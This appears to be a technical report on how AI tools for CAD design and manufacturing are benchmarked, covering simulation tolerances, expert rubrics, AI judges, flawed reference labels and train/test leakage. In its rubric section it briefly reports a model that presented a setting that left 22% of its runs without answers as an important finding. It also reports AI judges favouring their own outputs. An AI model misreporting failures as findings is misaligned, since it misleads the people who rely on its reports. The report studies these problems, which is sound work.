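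δ = | ln( (q_generated + ε) / (q_reference + ε) ) |

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a small constant that prevents trouble when a value is close to zero. For parts that are pulled or pushed, δ may not exceed ln 1.25 = 0.223, so the generated value must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference value. The logarithm treats a value 1.25 times too high and one 1.25 times too low as equally wrong. For accelerated parts, the limit on stress is looser, at ln 1.5 = 0.405. The evaluator repeats the comparison at every available size, and the largest δ decides the result.

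One generated flange shows why it does so. It passed at one size, but the program had wrongly tied the base of the cone and the circle of bolt holes to the flange's radius. When the evaluator reduced the radius to its minimum, the stress was 3.43 MPa, against 1.15 MPa in the reference. The difference is ln(3.43 / 1.15) = ln 2.98 = 1.09, far above either limit. The finite element software solved every size without an error, so a tester who checked only for solver errors would have missed the fault.

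The flange failed because it didn't behave like the reference, even though its stress of 3.43 MPa was less than 3% of the 125 MPa allowed for the benchmark's material. Here the mismatch was a good sign that the geometry was wrong, but in other cases the same rule would reject an improvement. If the reference part had a stress of 80 MPa and the generated part only 60 MPa, δ would be ln(80 / 60) = 0.288 and the part would fail for being too lightly stressed. The lower stress might mean that the part is needlessly heavy or that it is better designed. A company that cares only whether the part is strong and stiff enough can keep the absolute limits and drop the comparison, provided it knows the real loads. Singh and colleagues had to assign loads themselves because they didn't know the real ones.

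Across the eight models, the generated part passed in 593 of 1,726 comparisons, or 34%. Models that produced more parts fit for simulation were no more likely to match the reference when those parts were simulated. Faults like the flange's, which appear only at sizes other than the original, were fairly rare, with the verdict changing in 22 of 435 cases. The simulations cover only simple loads on isolated parts, so a slender strut could pass and then buckle in use.

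The eight models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V, Kimi K2.5, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, all of which now have successors. Each had one attempt per task, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and couldn't run its program and fix the errors. An engineer using a current tool would normally allow more attempts, fuller reasoning and debugging, so the pass rates are a poor guide to what such a tool can do. The gaps between the levels are more likely to last, because a program can run without errors and still build the wrong part.

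Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, go further and do not compare designs with a reference at all. Their benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including mechanical systems, structures, robotics, control and analogue circuits. They point out that design tasks have no unique "golden design". For example, infinitely many controllers would keep a stirred tank at the right temperature. Each task still includes a reference design, to prove that the requirements can be met.

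A script extracts the proposed design from the model's answer, usually simulates it in software suited to the field, and awards up to 100 points. It also records whether the design met every requirement. Partial credit distinguishes near misses from useless designs. For example, a controller that is stable but meets only some of its performance targets might get 20 points. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time, and GPT-4o passed 16% of the time. No model passed any analogue circuit task, and the best result in mechanical systems was 29%. These models, too, are now several generations old.

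Guo and colleagues ran each task three times. Of the tasks that a model solved at least once, o3 solved 61% all three times and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 20%. A buyer who tried Gemini 2.0 Flash once and saw it succeed could easily have been misled about its reliability.

On a subset of 71 tasks, the models received their scores and simulation logs and could try again, and o3's pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. This is closer to how engineers work, but the model revised its design using feedback from the same script that scored it. A company that tests a tool this way should keep some load cases or operating conditions out of the feedback and use them only for the final score.

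### Expert rubrics

Some qualities are hard to measure or simulate, such as whether a design is sensible or well justified. For these, testers ask experts to score each proposal against a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. *PCFBench* (2026), a benchmark on designing optical fibres, has six criteria: valid physics, correct quantities, feasible fabrication, improved performance, coherence and quality of justification. Two experts scored 120 proposals and agreed well enough that settling their disagreements barely changed the ranking of the models.

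Cohen's kappa (κ), the usual measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two engineers each accept 70 of 100 designs and give the same verdict on 80. If each had accepted 70% at random, they would be expected to both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and so to agree on 58%. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible above chance, which is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

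Agreement is lower when the criteria involve taste. In *TO-Agents* (2026), AI agents adjust the shape of load-bearing structures to suit a person's stated preferences. Kappa between the human reviewers who scored the results ranged from 0.22 to 0.58, so a design's score depends a good deal on who reviews it.

The total can also hide a fatal fault. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, using rubrics that reflect what it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that their work on every task would still have been rejected or sent back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding. Similarly, a bracket that meets nine out of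 ten criteria is useless if the one it fails is carrying the load. Testers can make some criteria compulsory, so that a design that fails any of them scores zero.

Experts can instead compare the AI's work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* does this with the Remote Labor Index, which includes CAD projects. It counts a project as automated if human evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as a paid professional's "gold-standard" version. The two versions can look quite different, because the evaluators judge quality, not similarity. This method is expensive because people have to examine every result again whenever the tool changes.

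### AI judges

Many testers give the rubric to another AI model to save that cost. Text2CAD-Bench, for example, shows a model eight views of each generated part and asks it five questions about the part's features, each scored from 0 to 10. The model can rate two different designs as good, which an overlap score cannot do. But its scores are useful only if they agree with those of competent engineers, and the evidence on that is mixed.

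*Text-to-CadQuery* (2025) reports the most favourable careful comparison between an AI judge and people. People looked at 159 pairs of pictures and decided whether the two parts matched, without knowing the AI judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. However, people's verdicts agreed with a strict geometric test on only 76% of the pairs (κ = 0.54). In 27 pairs, the people were unanimous but the judge and a geometric measure disagreed, and the people agreed with the judge in 23 of them. People and AI judges seem to notice and miss the same things in pictures. Both would probably miss a hole half a millimetre too small, so executable checks are better for dimensions.

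The AI judges do worse on questions of preference. In *TO-Agents*, the AI judge's agreement with the human reviewers was low on one set of designs, with kappas of 0.12 to 0.16, and no better than chance on another, with kappas of −0.11 to 0.02. Its average scores still followed the reviewers' averages. A judge like this could help a developer see whether a new version of a tool is better overall, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to accept a particular design.

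Other studies report figures that look stronger than the evidence behind them. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.975 between its AI judge and nine engineering students. But the students saw the judge's scores while they were rating, so it is hard to know how they would have marked the work on their own. *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark on engineering diagrams, compared its AI scores with those of an expert who had marked the answers independently, and found a kappa of 0.40. This test was fairer but covered only 15 answers.

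Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of AI-generated images outside engineering, found that AI judges agreed with each other on 74% of comparisons, while people agreed on 54%. The best judge had a kappa of only 0.30 with the human majority. Most of the disagreement was about ties. The majority of people rated the two images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of judges did so in only 5. If AI judges of engineering designs also rarely call ties, they will often pick a winner between two equally good designs, and their agreement with each other will make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

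AI judges also tend to favour their own work. An early study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, had models score summaries written by themselves and by others. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3 points and a rival's 2, the rival's share was 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for an even split. A low share alone doesn't prove bias, because GPT-4's summary might have been better.

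More capable models may not be fairer judges. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce the bias and could make it worse. This matters to a manufacturer whose design assistant and judge are built on the same model, which can easily happen unintentionally.

The obvious way to avoid having a model mark its own answers is to use a judge from a different developer. In *Enginuity*, Claude Opus 4.7 marked GPT-5.2's answers and GPT-5.2 marked Claude's, but one judge may have been stricter than the other. RealCADBench used a single judge, Kimi K2.6, for every model, including Kimi K3, which comes from the same company. Kimi K3 came third on the judge's scores, behind GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but it might have scored lower with another judge.

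Which tool ranks first can also depend on the scoring method. No model in RealCADBench led on all four of its measures: valid output, the two kinds of overlap, and the judge's score. On 25 assemblies, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 alone with GPT-5.5 working through Codex, an agent that can run its program and correct it. The agent produced more valid assemblies and better overlap, but its judge score was about 7 points lower out of 100. The judge compares pictures of the result with the original request, not with the reference, so its score and the overlap measure different things.

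A company can test an AI judge before relying on it. Its engineers score a sample of designs without seeing the judge's scores, and the company checks whether the judge's scores match the engineers' as closely as the engineers' scores match each other. It can also add deliberately spoiled designs, like the mutants that Mallis and colleagues use, and count how many the judge marks down.

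## Where do the reference answers come from, and how often are they wrong?

Engineers take reference answers from expert judgement, physical measurement, simulation, standards tables, company records and, increasingly, other AI models. A test score measures how often a tool agrees with these answers, so a wrong reference answer counts against a tool that gets the case right. The draft Annex 22 would require reference answers to have a very high degree of correctness. A company may struggle to show that its answers meet this requirement, because checking an answer takes a better source than the one that supplied it.

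### Expert judgement

Inspectors often make mistakes. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment in which 82 inspectors in the US nuclear weapons industry checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the acceptable ones. If inspectors with these error rates labelled 1,000 parts, 100 of them defective, and looked at each part once, they would reject 85 defective parts and 315 acceptable ones. Almost four-fifths of the parts labelled defective would therefore be acceptable.

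So many false rejections are unusual. See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good parts. The error rate can be as low as 1 in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject tasks, but it is typically 20% to 30% for most inspection work, a figure from 1975. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. See and colleagues cite a recommendation to limit continuous inspection to two hours, which would be sensible for labelling sessions too.

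See found that using inspectors' confidence ratings to decide which parts needed another inspection did not effectively improve overall accuracy, which suggests that inspectors may not reliably identify their own doubtful labels.

Experts agree more on some questions than on others. In *PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on used phones, agreement between trained warehouse staff had a kappa of 0.94 for storage capacity, which they could read from a screenshot, and 0.81 for the severity of cosmetic damage. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), which uses photographs of discarded data-centre hardware, two annotators chose the same class for 74% of the images. An annotator who saw the same image again about 200 tasks later repeated the earlier answer 84% of the time. If slips are random and rarely coincide, an annotator gives their usual answer about √0.84 = 92% of the time. A tool that always gave that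 usual answer would therefore score only about 92% against the annotator's labels.

Outlines of defects vary too. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) points out that experts may agree that a defect is present but draw its edge differently, while benchmarks accept only one outline as correct. If one expert marks a pit as a square of 10 × 10 pixels and another marks 12 × 12 around the same centre, the overlap (IoU) is 100 / 144 = 0.69, so a tool that matched the first expert perfectly would get a mediocre score against the second.

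### How factories measure disagreement

Factories have long tested their inspectors and measuring gauges by having several people each measure the same parts several times. Repeatability is the variation when one person measures a part again, and reproducibility is the variation between people. If their standard deviations are 0.003 mm and 0.004 mm, the combined standard deviation is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005 mm. A part whose true size is 0.005 mm inside its limit then has about a 16% chance of measuring outside it, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. A part well inside the limit has almost no chance of this, so most wrong labels are on borderline parts.

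For pass-or-fail verdicts, the equivalent is an attribute agreement study. *Analysis Procedure of Inspection Errors Based on MSA Attribute Study Data Set* (Knop, 2020) reprints an example from the car industry's measurement systems manual. Three inspectors each judged 50 parts three times, and each part had a reference value. Inspector C's 150 verdicts were as follows.

| | Reference: reject | Reference: accept | Total |
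|---|---|---|---|
| C rejects | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| C accepts | 6 | 93 | 99 |
| Total | 48 | 102 | 150 |

C agreed with the reference in 42 + 93 = 135 of 150 verdicts, or 90%. Chance alone would produce agreement of (51/150 × 48/150) + (99/150 × 102/150) = 0.109 + 0.449 = 0.558. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558) = 0.77.

The manual rates a kappa of 0.75 or higher as excellent, and all three inspectors reached that. But inspector C accepted 6 of the 48 parts that should have been rejected, a miss rate of 12.5%, and the other two, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.92, each missed 6.3%. The manual's limit is 2% for an acceptable inspector and 5% for a marginal one, so all three would fail on misses. Their kappas could still be excellent because kappa gives a missed defect and a false alarm equal weight.

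A low kappa is still a useful warning. *Cohen's Kappa* (Harkins, 2026) gives an example in which two people using the same pass-or-fail gauge agreed on 74.3% of 35 parts, but their kappa was only 0.36.

In Knop's data, 28 of the 450 individual verdicts were wrong (6.2%), but the majority of the nine verdicts on each part was right for all 50 parts. The majority was only five to four on four of the parts, so a few different verdicts could have changed this result. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most of the inspectors share.

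When inspectors disagree, the rule for combining their verdicts can change the result. Suppose a lot passes if no more than one of 20 sampled parts is faulty. Three inspectors examine the same 20 parts, and each flags a different one. By majority vote, no part is faulty and the lot passes. If one inspector's flag is enough, three parts are faulty and the lot fails. Franceschini, Maisano and Mastrogiacomo (2025), in *Acceptance Sampling with Multiple Inspectors*, found contradictions of this kind among the methods that luxury clothing makers use. They recommend calculating Gwet's kappa, a measure of agreement between inspectors, and investigating or retraining when it is low. A company labelling a reference dataset should choose its rule before it sees the verdicts.

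### Measurements, simulations, tables and records

Physical tests can miss faults as well as mismeasure dimensions. In penetrant testing, an inspector applies a liquid that seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible. It is one of the most sensitive methods for finding surface defects, yet See and colleagues cite studies in which it detected only around 50% of them. Cutting a part open can show whether it has internal pores, but only along the cut, and the part is then unusable for other tests.

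Simulation can supply answers for designs that nobody has built. Its errors tend to be systematic because every case uses the same assumptions. For example, if engineers model bolted joints as perfectly rigid, the simulation will underestimate how far the parts move in every assembly with bolted joints. Running it again gives the same wrong answer, so repeatable results don't show that the answer is right.

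Standards tables are more dependable if people or software read them correctly. In the ISO system of limits and fits, an H7 hole may be up to 0.021 mm oversize if its nominal diameter is over 18 mm and up to 30 mm, and up to 0.025 mm if it is over 30 mm and up to 50 mm. A script that put 30 mm in the wrong row would give a wrong reference answer for every 30 mm H7 hole, and 30 mm is a very common size.

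Manufacturability rules depend on the factory. The software company aPriori says in *Does AI Really Help Find the Design Needle In A Haystack?* (2026) that its rule-based checks use the customer's settings for process, material and factory capability. A reference answer of "cannot be made" may therefore be right for one workshop but wrong for another that has a smaller cutter.

Company records show what people did, which may not have been right. aPriori points out that a model trained on past purchase costs will learn inflated prices if suppliers have overcharged for years. It adds that engineers' comments on earlier designs may be inconsistent and need validation. aPriori sells an alternative to such models, but both points are sound. *Datasets in design research* (Arjomandi Rad, Hajali and colleagues, 2024) also describes real-world design data as often noisy, incomplete and inconsistent,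 and notes that companies are reluctant to share it.

Records can also contradict each other, so labellers need a rule about which to believe. In *PhoneValue-Bench*, diagnostic screenshots take priority over the seller's description. A factory could give a measurement report priority over an operator's note, as long as both refer to the same part.

### Answers made or screened by AI

Describing a CAD model precisely takes an engineer a long time, so developers often have language models do it. If the description doesn't match the model, a tool that follows the description exactly will score lower. Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (*CADSmith*, 2026) found that in earlier datasets generated by language models, the reference geometry had "silently diverged from prompt intent". Some references had wrong dimensions, misplaced features or simplified shapes. The paper gives no error rate, so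 it is unclear how much this affected published scores.

Barkley and colleagues wrote the 100 reference programs for their benchmark by hand, ran each one to confirm that it produced a valid solid, and inspected the result by eye. This procedure is much better, but it can still miss small faults. Their AI system generated a frame for a four-rotor drone with small gaps between the arms and the hub. The frame passed the geometric checks and an AI judge's inspection of three views, and its overlap with the reference was 0.985. A person inspecting a reference part could easily overlook a similar gap.

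Other researchers have found faults in Text2CAD, a widely used dataset with machine-written descriptions. *CADFS* (2026) gives examples of descriptions that leave out part of the geometry. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) explains why the units and dimensions in these descriptions can differ from those in the CAD programs that later projects pair them with. The numbers in the text come from a simplified specification, while the programs are rebuilt from the original sequence of commands.

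One remedy is to rewrite the descriptions. *CADmium* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to do this for all 176,017 models. The new descriptions are shorter and more natural, but the old ones scored higher on completeness, which matters when each description has only one reference shape. *Text2CAD-Bench* instead uses a smaller set of 600 human-verified pairs of text and geometry.

Software can check whether a program builds the right shape. *CAD-WAM* (2026) converted the 178,238 models in the DeepCAD dataset into programs, ran them, and compared the results with the original solids. It kept the 176,226 (98.9%) that matched. This check catches conversion errors but does not test whether the accompanying text describes the same part.

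*Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026) reports in unusual detail how much human correction such data need. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn about 12,000 requests for objects, such as a dining table, into CAD programs. Experts then reviewed every program. They accepted 69.5% unchanged, made small corrections to 26.5% and completely redesigned 4.0%, so about three in ten had some fault before the review.

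GPT-5 also screened the designs before people saw them. In a separate comparison, it agreed with professional industrial designers on 93.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but the designers failed about one in ten of the designs it had passed. The GPT-5 evaluator's published instructions were also lenient. It was supposed to judge relative proportions instead of absolute dimensions, and to pass a requirement if the pictures were ambiguous. That may be good enough for a picture of a table, but not for a machined part, whose actual dimensions need to be checked.

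Li and colleagues had to construct most of RealCADBench's references. For tasks that start from a computer-rendered picture, the reference is the CAD file that produced the picture. For product photographs, engineering drawings and text, the manufacturer's file is usually unavailable, so the team had several methods propose 3D models. They used Gemini to edit the surviving proposals and Gemini 3 Pro to screen them for quality and consistency with the picture. Five CAD practitioners scored the remaining candidates and accepted a reference only after cross-checks. They kept only the candidates that scored at least 8, about 17% of the total.

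This process should remove obvious errors, but it cannot recover information missing from the input. A photograph of a bracket's front doesn't show the depth of a pocket in its back, so the reference may contain a guess, and a tool that guesses differently will score lower. Selection may also have made the benchmark easier, because an item was kept only if one of the proposing methods could model it well.

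Li and colleagues did not test any of the models that built the references. But one of those models, Gemini 3 Pro, is closely related to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest combined score on single parts (0.551, against 0.548 for GPT-5.5). If the two Gemini models tend to produce similar shapes, that could explain such a small lead, although there is no direct evidence that it does.

### What wrong answers do to a score

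Suppose a tool is right 97% of the time and 4% of a dataset's yes-or-no answers are wrong, independently of the tool's mistakes. The tool agrees with the reference when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured agreement is 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04 = 93.2%. A company with a 95% pass mark would reject it. A tool would have to be right 98.9% of the time to pass, and a perfect tool would score only 96%.

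If the company knows the error rate e of its reference answers, it can estimate the tool's true accuracy from the measured agreement m as (m − e) / (1 − 2e). Here that gives (0.932 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 97%. The correction works only if the tool's errors are independent of the errors in the reference answers, and the company must carefully audit a sample of labels to estimate e.

Wrong labels distort measured sensitivity more when faults are rare. The hypothetical drawing reviewer flagged 46 of 50 faulty drawings, a sensitivity of 92%. Suppose the experts had also mislabelled 9 (2%) of the 450 sound drawings as faulty. The reviewer would correctly pass nearly all of these nine, and each pass would count as a miss. Its measured sensitivity would fall to about 79%, while its measured accuracy would fall only from 93.8% to about 92%.

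Errors of this uneven kind can also change which tool looks best. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked a test of whether AI models report objects that are not in a photograph. The "yes" answers contained more errors than the "no" answers, and correcting them changed the ranking of the models considerably. An audit for *VL-DocIR* (2026), a benchmark on finding pages in documents, found problems in 54 of 800 entries (6.75%), but correcting them did not change the order of the twelve methods. A stable ranking helps a company choose between tools, but not decide whether one tool has reached 95%.

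Each wrong answer in the test set affects a model's score directly. Developers sometimes argue that a model tolerates label errors, but this applies to training, where a model can learn the general pattern despite scattered mistakes. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), randomly changing 5% of the training labels lowered a defect detector's average precision by only 0.006.

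The score can also be too high, if the tool and the reference make the same mistakes. Suppose again that the tool is wrong in 3% of cases and the reference in 4%, but the reference contains every mistake the tool makes. They agree on those 3% and on the 96% where both are right, so the measured agreement is 99%. The tool that failed the 95% pass mark now passes it easily, and you can't tell why from the score alone.

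A model and its reference answers are likely to share mistakes when the training and test labels come from the same place. A model trained on labels from inspectors who overlook fine cracks will learn to miss them too, and a test labelled by the same inspectors will score those misses as correct. A surrogate model, which predicts the results of a slow simulation, can match the simulation perfectly and repeat all its errors. If a related model wrote the reference answers, an AI tool may match them because both misread drawings in the same way.

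A company can reduce this risk by getting the test answers from a different source than the training answers. For example, in *E-Waste-Bench*, AI models labelled the training images and people labelled the test images. The models' labels matched the human labels on 77.9% of the test images that people had assigned to a hardware class. If the models had labelled both sets, a tool that learned their mistakes could have scored well.

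### The missing-outcome problem

Many recommended settings cannot be scored against production records, even perfectly accurate ones, because the factory has never used those settings. If a factory has always moulded a part at 190 to 200 °C and an AI tool recommends 215 °C, the records cannot show whether the recommendation is good. Counting it as wrong because it differs from past practice would only test whether the tool imitates the operators.

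*Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings* (2025) formalizes the problem using records that contain the circumstances x, the action taken a, and the outcome Y(a) that followed, but not the outcomes of the other possible actions. The recorded outcomes can also be misleading. If operators raise the temperature only when damp material is causing trouble, hot runs will have more recorded defects even if the heat helped.

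The most direct way to get missing reference answers is a designed experiment, in which engineers choose combinations of settings in advance and run them in random order. Testing every combination of two values each of temperature, pressure and cooling time takes 2³ = 8 runs. Testing every combination of three values each of five settings takes 3⁵ = 243. Engineers can run a fraction of these if they assume that the effects of some settings do not depend on the values of others, but the assumption may be wrong. The results apply only to the machine, material and range of values in the experiment, so a recommendation outside those conditions still has no reference answer.

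A trial lot is a cheaper way to test one recommendation. The factory makes a small batch with the recommended settings and another with its usual ones, and compares them. This works well for large differences but poorly for rare defects. If the new settings spoil 1% of parts, a lot of 100 will contain no spoiled parts 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). The result may also not hold in normal production, because one lot may use a single delivery of material and be made on an unusually good day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a similar method in online advertising, where Meta tests a new version of its bidding software on a small share of live traffic before launching it more widely.

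The third remedy, reweighting, uses existing records if a system chose the settings partly at random and logged the probability of each choice. Among the records that match the new tool's recommendations, it gives more weight to those where the old system made a choice it rarely made. Suppose a factory moulded 500 batches of dry material and 500 of damp, and its software chose low pressure with probability 0.9 and high pressure with probability 0.1. A new tool recommends low pressure for dry material and high pressure for damp.

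| Batches that match the new tool | Number | Good | Weight of each | Weighted good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry material, low pressure | 450 | 441 | 1 / 0.9 | 490 |
| Damp material, high pressure | 50 | 45 | 1 / 0.1 | 450 |

A simple average of the matching batches gives 486 / 500 = 97.2% good. This is too high because nine-tenths of those batches used dry material, which is easier to mould, while damp material makes up half the work. Weighting the two equally gives an estimate of (490 + 450) / 1,000 = 94.0%.

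The estimate depends heavily on the 50 damp batches, because each counts as ten. If just three more of them had been bad, the estimate would have dropped to 91%. If the old software had never used high pressure, there would be no batches to reweight. Most factory records are even worse, because a person chose the settings for reasons nobody wrote down, so the probability of each choice is unknown.

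A factory that expects to test AI recommendations later can plan its records for that purpose. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which is mainly about services such as film and music streaming, shows how to set the probability of choosing each option in advance so that later estimates are as accurate as possible. But the company may not yet know which tools it will want to evaluate, and it has to keep performance acceptable while it collects the data. In a factory, that means varying the settings only within limits that engineers already consider safe, so the records still can't be used to evaluate a recommendation outside those limits.

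## How do test answers leak into the model's training?

Even if every reference answer is correct, the score is misleading when the tool has already learned the answers. This often happens because developers split their data in a way that puts nearly identical cases in both the training and test sets, so the model can match a test case to one it was trained on. Someone copying the test set into the training data is rarely the cause.

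Suppose a foundry photographs each of 100 castings ten times, and its developers randomly put 800 of the 1,000 photographs in the training set and 200 in the test set. About 89 castings will have at least one photograph in the test set. A casting is new to the model only if all ten of its photographs are in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2¹⁰, or one in ten million. Every casting in the test set is therefore almost certainly in the training set too. On average, the training set contains about seven other photographs of the casting in each test photograph (9 × 0.8 = 7.2).

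When photographs of the same casting are in both the training and test sets, a model can get test photographs right without learning anything about cracks. If one cracked casting has an unusual stain, the model can learn to reject anything with that stain, and it will get the remaining photographs of that casting right. The stain won't help it judge new castings. Splitting the data by object fixes this, with all the photographs of 80 castings in the training set and all those of the other 20 in the test set. The two sets are the same size as before, but the test now measures how the model does on castings it has never seen.

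### The Case Western Reserve bearings

The best-documented example is a set of vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), long a standard test for AI that diagnoses machine faults. The experimenters machined pits, 0.007 to 0.028 inches wide, into the inner ring, outer ring or a ball of individual bearings. They ran each damaged bearing in an electric motor at up to four loads and recorded the vibration for about ten seconds each time. They had only one pair of healthy bearings.

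Researchers who use these data cut the recordings into short windows. Many then split the windows at random between training and test sets, while others train on some loads and test on another. Testing on a new load is less demanding than it sounds, because the bearings are the same ones used in training. Hendriks (2021), in *Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, notes that this overlap is not obvious without a close look at the dataset's download page.

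Hendriks tested six neural network set-ups, which had to choose between seven answers: healthy, or one of three fault types at either end of the motor. The best network averaged 95.0% accuracy when the data was split by load, but only 53.1% when it was split by pit size, which put different damaged bearings in the training and test sets. Each of the six set-ups lost between 37 and 55 percentage points. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox later presented the new split in a journal article, *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (2022).

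Leakage may not explain the whole fall. The networks learned from 18 damaged bearings under the split by load but only six under the split by pit size, so they saw less variety. The new test was still too easy in one respect, because the same healthy bearings were in both the training and test data.

Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches*, trained on faults at one end of the motor and tested on faults at the other, but had healthy recordings in both the training and test sets. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, report that one of Abburi and colleagues' simpler models fell from 85.8% to 69.5% accuracy. Rosa and colleagues got around the shortage of healthy bearings by having their model answer a separate yes-or-no question for each fault type.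 Bearings with other faults can then serve as the "no" examples in training, and all the healthy recordings can go in the test set.

The most convincing experiment keeps the model fixed and changes only the test set. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, trained networks on just three recordings each, one per fault type, all at the same load and pit size. The networks' average AUROC was between 99.8% and 100% on the same three bearings at other loads, depending on how the signal was presented. It was 63% to 64% on bearings with other pit sizes, not far above the 50% of random scoring. Less varied training cannot explain this gap, because the networks were identical in both tests. The difference in pit size might explain some of it, but this cannot be checked with the CWRU data, which contain only one bearing for each combination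 of fault type, pit size and position in the motor.

In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik found a similar gap with other models, measured by the F1 score averaged over the possible answers.

| Study of the CWRU data | Measure | Same damaged bearings in training and test | Different damaged bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendriks, best network | Accuracy | 95.0% | 53.1% |
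| Abburi and colleagues, one simple model | Accuracy | 85.8% | 69.5% |
| Vieira and colleagues, fixed networks | AUROC | 99.8% to 100% | 63% to 64% |
| Knap and colleagues, best model for each test | Average F1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Leakage inflates scores more on some datasets than on others. Vieira and colleagues repeated their experiment on naturally worn bearings from Paderborn University. With the raw signal, AUROC was 54% on new bearings, 87% on familiar bearings under new operating conditions, and 99% on repeat recordings under familiar conditions. On University of Ottawa data, swapping some of the new bearings in the test for familiar ones raised the score by only 3 to 6 points. So a buyer can't correct a score inflated by leakage by subtracting a standard amount.

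Leakage can also make the wrong model look best. In a simulation by Vieira and colleagues, no method could truly exceed 90.3% accuracy, yet a logistic regression model scored higher than that on bearings it had trained on. It looked better than a small decision tree, but the tree did better on new bearings once the training set included at least four bearings. On the CWRU data, split to avoid leakage, a random forest using hand-designed features had an AUROC of 85%, while the deep network reached 75% at best.

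These problems are well known, but the practice has continued. Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 40 of 41 studies that used the CWRU data had designs vulnerable to this bias. They also examined 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results above 97%.

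### Design families, production runs and preprocessing

Splitting the data by object doesn't always prevent leaks, because two brackets that differ by 2 mm are separate objects but almost the same design. The public benchmark BenchCAD has 17,900 parts in 106 families, such as springs and bevel gears, averaging about 170 parts each. With a random split, nearly every test part would have close relatives in the training set. In *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with and without ten of the families. Its overall score on those ten was 0.82 when they were in the training data and 0.46 when they were not.

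The relevant figure depends on the intended use. A spring manufacturer that wants help with springs can reasonably train on some springs and test on others, provided that no test part is a near copy of a training part. A company that wants help with new kinds of product should split its data by design family and expect a result closer to the lower figure.

Parts from the same production run also resemble each other, because they share a material delivery, a worn tool and a lamp. Leakage can even occur when neighbouring moments of one recording are split between training and testing. When Vieira and colleagues trained on the first 80% of each Ottawa recording and tested on the last 20%, AUROC was 99.9% to 100%, compared with 87% to 90% on new bearings. To prevent leakage, developers can keep each batch on one side of the split, or train on earlier dates and test on later ones. Splitting by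 date also stops the model from learning about conditions that arose only after the test cases.

If the tool will be used in new factories or on new machines, the developers should hold out whole sites or machines for testing. Vieira and colleagues recommend this for bearing monitors, and suggest splitting the data by sensor when nobody has recorded which bearing is which. A sensor can pick up vibrations from a neighbouring bearing, so it is safer to keep data from neighbouring sensors on the same side of the split.

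Test answers can leak despite a careful split if the developers process the data before splitting it. Suppose they measure 1,000 properties of 40 parts, keep the ten that best predict defects across all 40, and only then set aside ten parts for testing. Some of those properties will have matched the defects by chance, including in the test parts, so the test score will be too high. Rescaling all the data by their overall average leaks information in the same way, though usually much less.

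Cutting recordings into overlapping windows is riskier. Hendriks used windows that shared 97% of their length with the next one. If a developer shuffles windows like these before dividing them into training and test sets, most test windows will have an almost identical neighbour in training. Knap and colleagues avoid both problems by assigning whole recordings to training or test before cutting the windows, and by calculating any rescaling from the training data alone.

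### Public answers and language models

Companies train language models on text and code from much of the web, so a benchmark with downloadable answers can easily end up in the training data. BenchCAD's answers are programs that build the parts, and all 17,900 are free to download. A leak would also affect newer benchmarks that borrow parts from BenchCAD, such as CADEngBench.

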